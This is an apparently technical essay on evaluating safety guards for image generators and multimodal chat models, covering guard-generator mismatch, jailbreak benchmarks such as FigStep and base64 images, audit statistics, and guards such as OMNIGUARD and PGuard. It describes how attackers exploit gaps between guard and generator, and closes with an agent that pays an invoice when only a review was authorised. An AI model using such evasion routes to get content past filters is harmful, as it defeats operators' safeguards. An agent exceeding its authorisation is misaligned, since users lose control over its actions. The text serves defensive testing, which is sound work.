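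To measure mismatch, let g(x) be 1 if the guard flags prompt x and 0 otherwise. Let u(x) be the probability, over different starting noise, that the unguarded generator draws an unsafe picture from x. If the guard's purpose is to stop unsafe pictures, g should be 1 where u is high and 0 where u is low. But the guard and the generator were trained differently, so g and u can disagree.

### Word order and negation

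A guard's classifier learns to reproduce labels on text, while a denoiser learns to reproduce pictures from captions. The text encoder between them may have learned a third task. CLIP learned to pick the caption that belongs to a picture, which often requires knowing only which words the caption contains, not their order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) found in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* that CLIP and similar models matched pictures to captions almost as well when the captions' words were shuffled.

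The models also had to choose between sentences such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", where guessing gives 50%. CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations, 61% on verbs and 62% on matching adjectives to objects. This matters for safety because "a woman kicking a ball past a man" and "a woman kicking a man past a ball" use the same words. A guard built on a modern language model should tell them apart, but a generator that relies on CLIP may draw either scene for either prompt.

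Negation is harder still for CLIP. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested whether CLIP-type models could match a picture to the right one of four captions, which differed in what they affirmed or denied. The best score was 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On one set of pictures, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct caption said something was present, and 3% of the time when it said something was absent. Models with seven times as many parameters did no better. The training data is probably part of the reason, since at most 0.7% of the captions used for pretraining contain a negation (*Not Just What's There*, 2026), and those captions often don't fit their pictures (*Know "No" Better*, 2025).

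The problem persists even in generators that use a language model as their encoder. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, tested prompts such as "a desk without a lamp". On FLUX.2-klein and Qwen-Image-2512, which both use Qwen language models, annotators saw the negated object or property in 87.3% of the pictures. The annotators often disagreed, so the exact share is uncertain, but it is far too high for their disagreement to explain.

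Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, found a similar weakness with a different method. Nine of the eleven generator configurations they tested did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3% for colours but hardly changed for "near" and "far from". They also gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder trained to handle negation, which raised its overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%. *Know "No" Better*, which introduced that encoder, had reported that it helps generators, but its test used only 107 negated prompts. NegT2IBench is larger and therefore the better guide, and its results suggest that much of the problem lies outside the encoder.

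If a prompt asks for a field hospital "with no blood", a guard that understands negation will pass it, but the generator may well include blood in the picture anyway. A crude filter that blocks the word "blood" would prevent that picture, though only because it ignores the "no". Neither benchmark used harmful content, so these results don't show how often this happens with unsafe concepts.

### Languages and dialects

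In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared generators on 30 long unsafe prompts in English and in Chinese, with ten pictures per prompt. In English, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 28.0% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 61.3% of those from Janus Pro, a multimodal language model that also generates pictures. In Chinese, the figures were 0% and 19.7%. Stable Diffusion's figure fell to 0% because it couldn't interpret the Chinese prompts and returned damaged or unrelated pictures, not because it was any safer.

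A guard that misses Chinese prompts would therefore cause no measurable harm on Stable Diffusion 3.5. An operator could run it for months without noticing the gap, but would notice it immediately after switching to Janus Pro.

Gaps of this kind are likely because guards learn mostly from English. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) found that 98.4% of the prompts in the safety datasets it covers are in English. Newer guard models officially support many more languages (119 for Qwen3Guard), but *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that much of their multilingual training data is machine-translated English. *Going PLACES* (2026) reports that mixing languages within a prompt can also change a prompt classifier's verdict.

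Mismatch also occurs within English. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 4,616 Standard American English prompts in five other dialects. They ran three text filters on the results: NSFW-T, a small open classifier; Latent Guard, the concept-list method described earlier; and OpenAI's moderation service. The table covers three of the five dialects.

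| Filter | Prompts flagged | Standard American | African American | Chicano | Jamaican |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | Harmless | 15.6% | 32.4% | 43.8% | 8.0% |
| Latent Guard | Harmful | 37.3% | 52.4% | 45.2% | 41.7% |
| OpenAI moderation | Harmful | 30.0% | 26.9% | 28.2% | 25.4% |

Dialect hardly affected the pictures made by the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two image classifiers gave its pictures average scores of 9.6 and 51.3 when the harmful prompts were in standard English, and no dialect moved either average by more than 1.9 points. So the filters' classifications changed even though the pictures stayed much the same. Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain this change, because random typos that shifted the CLIP embedding just as far had much less effect on NSFW-T's false alarms.

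Kim and colleagues largely removed the effect by retraining. A classifier trained only on standard English was 95.0% accurate on average but 68.2% accurate on its worst combination of dialect and harm label. Once dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, the average gap in false-alarm rates shrank to about a tenth of a percentage point. This fix takes little enough effort to be worth trying, though I would expect a smaller improvement on real users, because no native speaker wrote or checked the prompts and the same language model produced both the training and the test data.

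### Inputs the guard never receives

A guard on the user's prompt has no access to anything that enters the pipeline later. If a prompt enhancer rewrites the request, the generator draws from text that the guard has not checked. The enhancer may add a detail that makes a borderline request explicit, or soften the request so that it no longer needs blocking. Running the guard on the rewritten prompt fixes this, but uses one enhancer call for each request that the guard then refuses.

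Reference pictures are harder for a guard to check. Many generators accept pictures along with an instruction such as "put these two people in the same room", and a classifier can't detect the harm from that sentence alone if it depends on who the people are. Checking each picture separately may also miss it. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) tests sets of pictures that are harmless individually but harmful in combination. Even when the test joined each set into a single image, four commercial moderation services flagged only 10% to 30% of the harmful sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general multimodal model, flagged 71%, but also flagged about 10% of the harmless sets. A guard for an image editor needs a model that can take the instruction and all the pictures together and relate them to each other.

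### RevGen: the same prompts on five generators

Sometimes the guard and the generator interpret a prompt the same way, and the mismatch comes from the labeling policy. Labels usually describe the prompt's text, but the harm is in the picture. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) uses a standard set of 50 short prompts whose wording is entirely innocent but which reliably lead image generators to produce nudity. A guard trained on text labels has no basis for flagging them.

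The opposite case is more common, and *InGuard* measures it. Its benchmark, RevGen, has 10,000 test prompts, of which 2,400 are labelled as pornography. The hit ratio is the share of prompts for which the labelling model, Qwen3.7-Plus, classified the picture generated without the guard as unsafe. The table gives this ratio for the pornography prompts and for the sexual prompts in three older benchmarks.

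| Generator | RevGen | Ring-A-Bell | I2P | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 76.9% | 60.3% | 12.8% | 25.5% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 64.1% | 50.0% | 16.5% | 11.2% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 51.7% | 44.8% | 4.3% | 2.7% |
| InternVL-U | 47.1% | 44.8% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 30.5% | 52.8% | 3.2% | 1.2% |

For every 1,000 RevGen prompts, a guard that blocks them all would stop 769 unsafe pictures and 231 safe ones on HunyuanImage-2.1, but 305 unsafe and 695 safe ones on FLUX.2-klein. The guard's verdicts and its accuracy on the text are the same in both cases. With 2,400 prompts, the sampling error on the share of unsafe pictures is about one percentage point for each generator, so chance can't account for the difference.

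Several of the encoder checkers described earlier are well regarded partly because of their high recall on two older benchmarks, I2P and MMA-Diffusion. But on FLUX.2-klein, blocking 1,000 of the sexual prompts in I2P would stop about 32 unsafe pictures. Recall on those prompts may still show that a classifier works, but it is a poor measure of how many unsafe pictures the classifier would stop on a current generator.

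Part of the gap between prompts and pictures comes from the labels. RevGen counts a prompt as pornographic from level 3 (lingerie) upward, but counts a picture only if it shows genitals, nipples or a sexual act. A generator can therefore follow a level 3 prompt and produce a picture that counts as safe. The generator's ability to draw the subject also matters. For prompts that name Doraemon, between 82.6% and 94.0% of the pictures were recognisable as the character, compared with 21.6% to 67.4% for Elsa, although the prompts name both characters equally clearly. RevGen doesn't show why the generators differ so much on pornography. Filtered training data, a different architecture or the tendencies of the labelling model could each contribute.

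### Are the other 695 blocks mistakes?

Under a policy on intent, the 695 refusals were correct because the users asked for pornography on a service that doesn't allow it. Whether the generator would have managed to draw it doesn't matter. Under a policy on outcomes, all 695 look like false alarms, because the users would have received acceptable pictures.

But a single safe picture doesn't prove that a prompt is safe. RevGen used one fixed random seed, and users can ask again. Suppose each prompt has a 30.5% chance of an unsafe picture every time. Over four pictures, the chance of at least one is

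1 − (1 − 0.305)⁴ ≈ 77%,

and most of the 695 blocks turn out to be justified. Now suppose instead that 305 of the prompts always give an unsafe picture and the other 695 never do. Four attempts then change nothing, and the 695 blocks are all unnecessary. RevGen's data fit both assumptions, and only several pictures per prompt could separate them.

The choice of policy can also hide the mismatch. InGuard reports that its complete system disturbs 2.8% of benign requests on FLUX.2-klein, but it counts a request as benign only if both the prompt and the picture are safe. Its prompt classifier flagged 46.8% of the requests that gave safe pictures on that generator, or about 2,650 of the 10,000 requests. The 2.8% figure excludes any of these whose prompt carried a risk label. Some of them would get an edited picture rather than a refusal, but an operator with a policy on outcomes would still want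 to count them.

I think an operator should decide separately for each category, before measuring anything, whether to judge the guard by the request or by the picture. For sexual images of children, the request alone justifies a refusal, and the hit ratio is irrelevant. For lingerie or a cartoon character, the picture matters, and a guard that blocks mostly harmless pictures performs poorly. Whatever the policy, it helps to report both how often the guard agrees with the label on the request and how many unsafe pictures it stops.

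### How to audit a guard against its generator

An audit compares the guard's verdict on each prompt with the picture the generator produces when nothing stops it.

1. Write down the policy for each category, and label every prompt by what it asks for.
2. Collect prompts in matched sets, with the same request in each language, dialect and style that the service receives. Include negated requests and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Have native speakers check the translations.
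3. Run the guard and record its score as well as its verdict, so that a later change of threshold doesn't require a new run.
4. Run the generator with every safety check switched off, in a closed environment, with at least four seeds per prompt. Leave out sexual content involving children: producing it is illegal in many countries even for a test, so the audit can check the guard only on text in that category.
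5. Label the pictures as unsafe, safe or failed, without showing the labeller the prompt.
6. Cross-tabulate verdicts and pictures, first for the whole set and then for each language, concept and style.

Labellers don't see the prompt because, if they knew what the user wanted, they might find it in an ambiguous picture. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for less obvious kinds of harmful pictures, gives its judge the prompt but tells the judge that the prompt "is not evidence that it appears" in the picture.

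The "failed" label matters because an audit with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels would make a generator that produces mostly damaged pictures look very safe. Leng and colleagues ran 50 slang-heavy prompts through Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and 80.0% of the pictures came out damaged. With harmless words in place of the unsafe ones, the share was 75.5%, so the damage came from the generator's difficulty with the language, not from avoiding unsafe content. Across all the generators in this test, the moderation service rated 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe.

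Here is an invented result for 500 English prompts and their Swahili translations, with one picture each to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Prompts | Unsafe picture | Safe picture | Failed picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, flagged | 190 | 30 | 5 |
| English, passed | 10 | 255 | 10 |
| Swahili, flagged | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| Swahili, passed | 50 | 220 | 100 |

Overall, the guard flagged 240 of the 300 prompts that gave unsafe pictures, a recall of 80%. Recall was 95% in English and 50% in Swahili. The 100 Swahili prompts that passed the guard and produced failed pictures do no harm today, but a better generator may turn some of them into unsafe pictures that the guard won't stop.

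Each cell needs enough unsafe pictures to support a conclusion. The standard error of a recall r measured on n unsafe pictures is √(r(1 − r)/n). When r is 50%, this is 5 percentage points with 100 pictures and 11 with 20. Getting 100 unsafe pictures per language takes about 330 harmful prompts at FLUX.2-klein's hit ratio and 130 at HunyuanImage-2.1's.

Matched prompts make smaller differences visible, because the audit can ignore all the pairs on which the guard gave the same verdict twice. Kim and colleagues use McNemar's test for this. If the guard flagged only the dialect version in b pairs and only the standard version in c pairs, the test statistic is

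(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With b = 60 and c = 20, it is 1,600 / 80 = 20, which is strong evidence that dialect affects the verdict. The same calculation on the pictures shows whether dialect affects the generator.

The audit has to be repeated whenever the guard or the generator changes, including any change to the prompt enhancer, the fixed instruction around the prompt or the guard's threshold. Suppose a guard misses 5% of RevGen's pornographic prompts, and the ones it misses are as likely as the others to give unsafe pictures. For every 1,000 pornographic prompts, about 15 unsafe pictures get through on FLUX.2-klein. Switching to HunyuanImage-2.1 with the same guard raises that to about 38.

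### Why disagreement leaves room for evasion

To get past a guard, an attacker needs a prompt with g(x) = 0 and a high u(x). Such prompts exist only where the guard and the generator disagree. Each cause of mismatch described above creates some, because it makes the guard's score and the picture depend on different properties of the input, so one can change without the other.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk because attackers don't choose prompts at random. If a guard misses 1% of harmful prompts and the misses are independent, someone who tries 100 of them has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who knows where the two models disagree can do much better. Li, Wang and Wang (August 2026) reported in *Mind the Gap* that, on average across six filtered pipelines, 29.2% of their attacks produced an unsafe picture according to one image classifier,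 and 33.3% according to another.

An audit with ordinary prompts won't measure this rate, but it shows where the guard is weak. If recall is 95% in one language and 50% in another, the lower recall is a problem in ordinary use, and attackers can exploit it. Better training data can help with both problems.

### What sharing the encoder leaves open

Building the guard on the generator's own text encoder removes some of these differences. The guard then receives the same rewritten prompt as the generator, cut off at the same length. Gaps in the guard's language coverage also matter less, as they do for a guard that uses a chatbot's own activations to monitor that chatbot.

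The guard and the denoiser can still use different parts of the same vectors. The linear probe in the earlier example had weights w = (1.5, −1) and gave the activation (2, 1) a score of 0.73. It gives (4, 4) the same score, because 1.5 × 2 − 1 and 1.5 × 4 − 4 both equal 2. A denoiser that depends on the second number would receive 1 in one case and 4 in the other, and could draw quite different pictures. A linear probe's score depends on only one direction, even when the vectors are several thousand numbers long.

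Pooling the token vectors by averaging them discards more information. A two-token prompt with vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) has the same average as one with (2, 2) and (2, 2), so a classifier of any size that receives only the average can't tell them apart. The denoiser can treat the two prompts differently because it receives the separate vectors.

A probe can also detect information that the rest of the system fails to use. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear probes on CLIP's text vectors to identify the colour of a given object in captions such as "blue cylinder and red cube". The probes were right essentially every time. When CLIP had to match pictures to captions with the colours right or swapped, it scored between 50% and 56%, where guessing gives 50%. The probes' task is easier than it sounds,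 since probes still reached 85% on a text encoder trained to ignore which colour belongs to which object, but CLIP's vectors clearly contain more information than its matching uses. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, found that CLIP's embedding space also has a direction for negation, although CLIP doesn't normally use it.

Matching captions is a different task from generating images, so this is indirect evidence about generators. If denoisers behave the same way, though, a better probe could make the mismatch worse. The probe would correctly detect the negation in "no blood" from the encoder's vectors and pass the prompt, but the denoiser would still generate an image containing blood.

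RevGen offers more direct evidence. Qwen-Image-2512 and HunyuanImage-2.1 both use Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a text encoder, and InGuard's classifiers grade pornographic prompts almost equally well on both, but the hit ratio is 51.7% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 76.9% for HunyuanImage-2.1. HunyuanImage-2.1 also has a second, smaller encoder, and the two systems may wrap prompts differently, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the denoisers. I doubt that either difference explains a gap of 25 percentage points. The denoisers learned from different images, and the prompt alone doesn't show what they learned.

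Information from a reference picture may bypass the shared encoder. Qwen-Image's editing version sends the picture to the denoiser both through the text encoder and as a compressed latent, and a guard on the encoder covers only the first route.

The most promising remedy is to train the probe on labelled pictures from the generator, so that it predicts u(x) instead of a label on the text, as in the experiment proposed earlier for shared encoders. The probe can then learn that this generator tends to draw what a prompt forbids, or that it can't draw Elsa. It also depends on the denoiser as well as the encoder, so it needs new pictures and labels after every update to the generator, even if the encoder stays the same.

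## Testing the guard on multimodal jailbreak benchmarks

Chat models and many image generators accept pictures as well as text, and some chat models accept speech. Researchers test guards for these inputs mainly on multimodal jailbreak benchmarks, which are collections of requests that a chat model should refuse, presented in ways that make the model more likely to answer.

### What the benchmarks contain

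Some benchmarks present harmful text as images. FigStep does this with 500 harmful requests on ten topics. MML SafeBench also disguises the text, in five versions of about 500 images each. One version rotates the image, another mirrors it, and a third encodes the words in base64, as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

In other benchmarks, the picture shows what the request is about. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) has 5,040 question-picture pairs across 13 scenarios. It reports that the chat model LLaVA-1.5 tended to refuse a harmful question paired with an unrelated picture but answer it when the picture was related. The paper suggests that a related picture activates the part of the model that connects vision to language, which usually gets no safety training.

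In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use 2,241 pairs of a picture and a question that is harmless by itself. For example, "How do I get the most out of this?" is harmless next to a picture of a food mixer but not next to a picture of a weapon. They had GPT-4o write harmful questions and then rewrite them without the harmful wording. Some of the pictures came from existing collections and others from an image generator. Two detectors of sexual content flagged none of the pictures.

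*JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds the JailBreakV-28K benchmark from 2,000 harmful requests. It pairs 5,000 text jailbreaks with four kinds of picture (blank, random noise, natural and generated) to make 20,000 items. The other 8,000 are image-based attacks that use the methods of FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. The attack success rate here is the share of items for which Llama Guard judged the chat model's answer harmful. The text jailbreaks averaged 50.5% on ten open models, and the kind of picture made little difference, so the picture is almost irrelevant for most of the benchmark. No image-based attack exceeded 30% on any model.

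Spoken benchmarks contain harmful requests as recordings. AIAH has 350 of them, and researchers make more by running text benchmarks through a speech generator.

None of these benchmarks includes harmless items, and Hu and colleagues removed the pairs that turned out to be safe. Leaving them out is reasonable for testing whether a chat model refuses, but a guard also has to let harmless requests through.

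### When the question gives the harm away

A guard can do well on many of these benchmarks without using the picture. Hu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model that accepts pictures, on the question-picture pairs in four older benchmarks, and then on the questions alone. In each benchmark, just 0.3% to 0.9% of all pairs were flagged only when the picture was included.

That test probably overstates the problem, because Llama Guard 3 Vision is poor at combining pictures and text and may have missed the pairs in which the picture matters. Hu and colleagues got better evidence by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone to refuse harmful requests. The share of safe answers rose from 25.3% to 99.6% on VLSafe, one of the older benchmarks, but only from 6.6% to 14.0% on VLSBench. Three methods that trained on pictures and text together reached 21% to 35% on VLSBench.

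An operator should run a text-only probe on the same benchmark as the multimodal guard. If the probe scores as well as the guard, the benchmark result doesn't show whether the guard understands pictures.

### OMNIGUARD's image test

For images, Verma and colleagues built OMNIGUARD's classifier on Molmo-7B, an open model that accepts images. They used the U-Score to choose layer 22 of 28, computing it on images and their captions instead of sentences and their translations. They trained the classifier on 2,000 harmful image-text pairs from JailBreakV-28K and 1,024 from VLSafe, along with 517 harmless pairs from MM-Vet v2, a general test of multimodal models that they had also used to choose the layer.

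They compared OMNIGUARD with VLMGuard, a smaller classifier that they trained on the same pairs, and with Llama Guard 3 Vision. In the table, SafeBench is a set of 2,300 harmful requests from *SafeBench* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024). FigStep's requests are a different set with the same name. HADES and RTVLM are smaller collections of harmful pairs.

| Benchmark | OMNIGUARD | VLMGuard | Llama Guard 3 Vision |
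|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 100% | 99.8% | 47.4% |
| HADES | 100% | 98.0% | 76.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 99.8% | 92.2% | 31.9% |
| VLSBench | 92.2% | 74.5% | 4.0% |
| SafeBench | 91.6% | 73.9% | 68.4% |
| RTVLM | 89.0% | 94.0% | 56.5% |
| Average | 95.4% | 88.7% | 47.4% |

Verma and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but every item is harmful, so the figures measure recall. A guard that flagged everything would score 100% in every row. OMNIGUARD's false alarm rate on images is unknown, so its 6.7-point lead over VLMGuard could come from a better classifier or from a greater tendency to flag.

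The training data give some reason to suspect the second. About 85% of the training pairs are harmful. If the classifier's scores reflect that mix, an input that resembles both classes equally gets a score of

3,024 / (3,024 + 517) ≈ 0.85,

and a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. For text, Verma and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples.

The harmful and harmless pairs also come from different collections, which is how the text probes described earlier learned to recognise datasets instead of harm. A classifier can separate JailBreakV-28K from MM-Vet v2 by how the pictures look or how the questions are phrased, and a test set made up entirely of jailbreaks would not reveal this.

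The training set also shares attack methods with the tests. Verma and colleagues list JailBreakV-28K with 8,000 examples, which matches the size of its image-based part, so the 2,000 training pairs probably came from that part. It uses the methods of FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, so even if the requests differ, the training data probably included hundreds of pictures made in the same way. OMNIGUARD caught 100% of the requests in FigStep and 99.8% in MM-SafetyBench, but averaged 93.2% on the other four benchmarks. A stricter test would leave the FigStep and MM-SafetyBench methods out of the training data.

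VLSBench is the most interesting of the six because its questions contain no harmful wording. OMNIGUARD's 92.2% could mean that Molmo's activations represent what the question and picture mean together, or that the classifier flags most things that don't look like MM-Vet v2. A tester could tell these apart by replacing the pictures with harmless ones and keeping the questions. A guard that combines the two inputs would stop flagging most of the pairs.

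### What the base64 failure shows

OMNIGUARD caught an average of 99.6% of requests in four versions of MML SafeBench, but only 0.4% (about two images in 500) in the base64 version. That last result lowers its overall average to 79.7%.

To recognise a base64 request in a picture, a model has to copy a long, meaningless string and then decode it, and one skipped character can garble everything after it. Molmo-7B may well fail at either step, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that OMNIGUARD depends on its model's understanding. The classifier's training could also be the problem. The text version of OMNIGUARD was trained on eight ciphers, but nothing suggests that the image version's training pairs included encoded text. Asking Molmo to transcribe and decode a few harmless strings would show whether it can do both steps. If it can, adding encoded examples to the training data might fix the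 guard; otherwise, the guard needs a different model.

OMNIGUARD failed to flag almost all of the images of base64 text, even though its training data favoured flagging. Its other scores therefore can't come from flagging every picture of text. It may still flag any readable instruction in a picture, harmful or not.

Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 98.8% of the same images. It may have decoded the requests, or it may flag any encoded text. Testing it on a few hundred harmless messages in base64 would show which, but the benchmark doesn't include any.

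As with text, the failure matters most when the guard's model is separate from the system it protects, because a more capable chat model or an image service's prompt enhancer may be able to decode a request that Molmo can't.

### Spoken requests

For speech, Verma and colleagues used layer 21 of LLaMA-Omni 8B, a language model that accepts audio. They converted the English examples from OMNIGUARD's text training data into speech with Kokoro, a small speech generator. This training set is better than the one for images because it is balanced and both classes come from the same dataset.

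The audio guard averaged 93.1% accuracy across nine tests. It caught 91.1% of the AIAH requests and about 94% of the requests in the two spoken versions of SafeBench. It also caught between 90.4% and 98.9% of the harmful requests in five text benchmarks converted to speech with Kokoro.

Only the ninth test, a set of online comments called Jigsaw, includes harmless items. About half of its comments are harmless and the rest are toxic. The audio guard's accuracy on Jigsaw was 82.0%, its lowest score, while OMNIGUARD's text version reached 93.2% on the same comments in writing. A guard that flagged everything would score about 51% on Jigsaw and 100% on the other eight tests, for an average of about 95%, above OMNIGUARD's 93.1%. The Jigsaw result is therefore the best evidence of how well the guard works, though abusive comments aren't the same as harmful requests.

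Kokoro also produced the training speech and most of the test speech. Synthetic voices don't have the background noise, accents and interruptions of real callers, so a voice service operator would need recordings from its own users.

### PGuard and a second OmniGuard

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PGuard*, describe a guard from Alibaba that uses the activations of the multimodal model that is answering the user. The model processes picture tokens and text tokens as one sequence. At each token, PGuard takes the vectors from three layers, h₁ to h₃, and mixes them:

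gᵢ = e^(w·hᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(w·hⱼ), x = Σᵢ gᵢhᵢ,

where w is a list of learned weights. A different layer can therefore count most at each token. The simplest version classifies x directly. Another version also keeps running averages of each layer's vectors,

m_t = αh_t + (1 − α)m_(t−1), with α = 1 − e^(−1/λ),

for several values of λ. With λ = 10, α is about 0.095, and a token's contribution falls to 37% of its original size after ten more tokens. A larger λ preserves information from a picture that came much earlier.

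The running averages help much more with pictures than with text. On Qwen3.5-9B, they raised the average F1 from 0.635 to 0.741 on eight multimodal benchmarks, but only from 0.822 to 0.836 on six text benchmarks. Using a larger model also helped more with pictures. The simplest version's F1 on pictures rose from 0.635 with 9 billion parameters to 0.798 with 122 billion, while its F1 on text rose by less than 2 points. A small model may therefore be enough for guarding text, but it may not be enough for pictures.

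F1 on a benchmark without harmless items is easy to convert into recall. Every flag is correct, so precision is 1, and with recall R,

F1 = 2R / (1 + R), which gives R = F1 / (2 − F1).

PGuard's F1 of 0.763 on VLSBench thus corresponds to a recall of 0.763 / 1.237 ≈ 62%. The table converts F1 to recall in the same way for three benchmarks, assuming that Lin and colleagues added no harmless items to them. HiddenDetect is an earlier guard that checks a model's activations for signs of refusal. The last column shows the average false alarm rate on three collections of ordinary questions and descriptions with pictures.

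| Guard | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | VLSBench | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGUARD | 100% | 99.8% | 92.2% | Not measured |
| PGuard, running averages | 75% | 52% | 62% | 0.11% |
| HiddenDetect | 86% | 64% | 12% | 0.47% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 64% | 44% | 7% | 0.47% |

OMNIGUARD has by far the highest recall, but it is the only guard in the table without a measured false alarm rate, so we can't tell whether it is better than PGuard or just flags more inputs. PGuard clearly outperforms HiddenDetect and Llama Guard 4 on VLSBench, with fewer false alarms. But the comparison with HiddenDetect isn't entirely fair, because HiddenDetect ran on an older model, LLaVA-1.6-7B.

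PGuard's rate of 0.11% probably also understates how often it would flag harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The same version flagged 0.37% of ordinary written instructions from the Alpaca collection, but 14.5% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which sound alarming. Lin and colleagues have no equivalent of XSTest for pictures. They caution that fixed benchmarks don't show how PGuard would perform against attackers who adapt to it over several turns.

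The other recent guard, *OmniGuard*, shares OMNIGUARD's name but works differently. Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two whole models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on more than 210,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. Their guard generates a verdict, the categories of harm and an explanation.

On three sets of harmful and harmless images, the 7-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 74.9%. Llama Guard 3 Vision classified every image in the same test as safe, so its F1 was zero, but its accuracy was still 64.2%. The accuracy alone could wrongly suggest that the guard worked on these images. The result is weak evidence of its quality, though, because its developers designed it for conversations about images.

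Adding explanations to the training labels raised the guard's average F1 slightly, from 74.0% to 75.2% on images and from 63.7% to 65.8% on audio. The 7-billion-parameter guard's audio F1 was 87.8% on harmful and harmless prompts read by a speech generator, but only 43.7% on MuTox, a dataset of toxic speech. The two sets differ in content as well as in sound, but the gap is another reason not to judge an audio guard by synthetic requests alone.

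Zhu and colleagues report only accuracy for benchmarks that consist entirely of unsafe items, including MM-SafetyBench and AIAH, so those results have the same weakness as OMNIGUARD's. They also trained on all of VLSBench, so it can no longer be used to test their guard.

### Why these scores don't carry over to image generators

All of these benchmarks define harm by the answer a chat model might give. In JailBreakV-28K, requests for malware had the highest average attack success rate against chat models, at 57.9%, but an image generator can't produce working malware. In VLSBench, about 10% of the pairs concern cybercrime and 15% concern sexual content. A guard could therefore have a high average score and still do badly on the categories that matter most to an image service. Verma and colleagues don't break down OMNIGUARD's results by category.

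Other requests are harmless when sent to a chat model but harmful when sent to an image editor. If a user submits a photograph of a politician with the request "Put him in handcuffs", a chat model has nothing dangerous to explain, but an image editor could produce convincing false evidence of an arrest. A guard trained on chat questions is unlikely to have learned to flag such a request.

A chat model can read a request in an image and answer it, whereas an image-editing model might copy the words into the new picture, change their colour or ignore them. FigStep doesn't measure what an editing model does with the words, and its pictures are irrelevant to a generator that accepts only text.

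The benchmarks give some support to the general approach. PGuard's results on VLSBench, with its low false alarm rate on ordinary pictures, suggest that a multimodal model's activations contain information about harm that isn't evident from the question or the picture alone. An editor's guard needs this kind of information too, but its recall and false alarm rate have to be measured on a test built around editing requests.

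### A test set for an image editor

One can build such a test from groups of four examples, which combine each of two instructions with each of two pictures. For example, one picture might show a politician giving a speech, with a caption naming the event. The other might be a film still of an actor playing the same politician under arrest, captioned "scene from a film".

| Instruction | Photograph of the speech | Film still of an arrest |
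|---|---|---|
| Put him in handcuffs | Harmful: a fabricated arrest | Harmless: still labelled as fiction |
| Remove the caption | Harmless: the same speech | Harmful: fiction that looks like news |

Each instruction and each picture appears once in a harmful request and once in a harmless one. A guard that uses only the text, or only the picture, can't do better than chance. Neither can a guard that gives the instruction a score t and the picture a score p and adds them up, because

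(t₁ + p₁) + (t₂ + p₂) = (t₁ + p₂) + (t₂ + p₁).

The two harmful requests have the same total score as the two harmless ones, so if one harmful request scores higher than both harmless ones, the other scores lower than both. The AUROC within the group is therefore 0.5, whatever the scores are. To do better, a guard has to represent how the instruction changes the picture.

The final labels should come from the pictures the editor produces without a guard, as in the audit described earlier, because an editor can fail to carry out a risky request, like the generators in RevGen. For example, if the editor can't remove captions cleanly, the still from the film remains harmless and the group is no longer balanced. The test set should keep both the intended label and the label from the output. The AUROC of 0.5 for simple guards applies only to groups where the two labels agree, so the tester should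 report the other groups separately.

It also helps to record how severe the harm is and how well each input hides it. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this for chat models. An operator can then see whether the guard misses mild cases or serious ones, and whether it fails when only the picture shows signs of harm. All four requests in a group should go into the training data or all four into the test data. At least one type of request should appear only in the test data, so that the guard can't succeed by recognising how the examples were made.

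The set needs more harmless requests than these groups are likely to provide. If a guard flags none of n harmless requests, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Lin and colleagues report no false alarms for PGuard on MMStar, one of their three harmless collections. The published rates for MMStar move in steps of a third of a percentage point, which implies about 300 items, so PGuard's true rate there could be as high as 1%. To show that a guard flags fewer than 0.5% of harmless edits, a test needs at least 600 of them with no false alarms, and about 600 more for each language or category that needs its own guarantee.

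## Guarding an agent that uses tools

A guard for an image generator can wait for the finished picture and judge it on its own. An agent's output is a series of actions, such as reading a file, sending a message or moving money, and the same action can be right in one context and wrong in another. In an example from Jiao and Anderson, a user asks an agent to reconcile an invoice, and the agent pays it. The payment call has the right vendor and amount, and no message in the trajectory looks harmful, but the user had authorised only a review.

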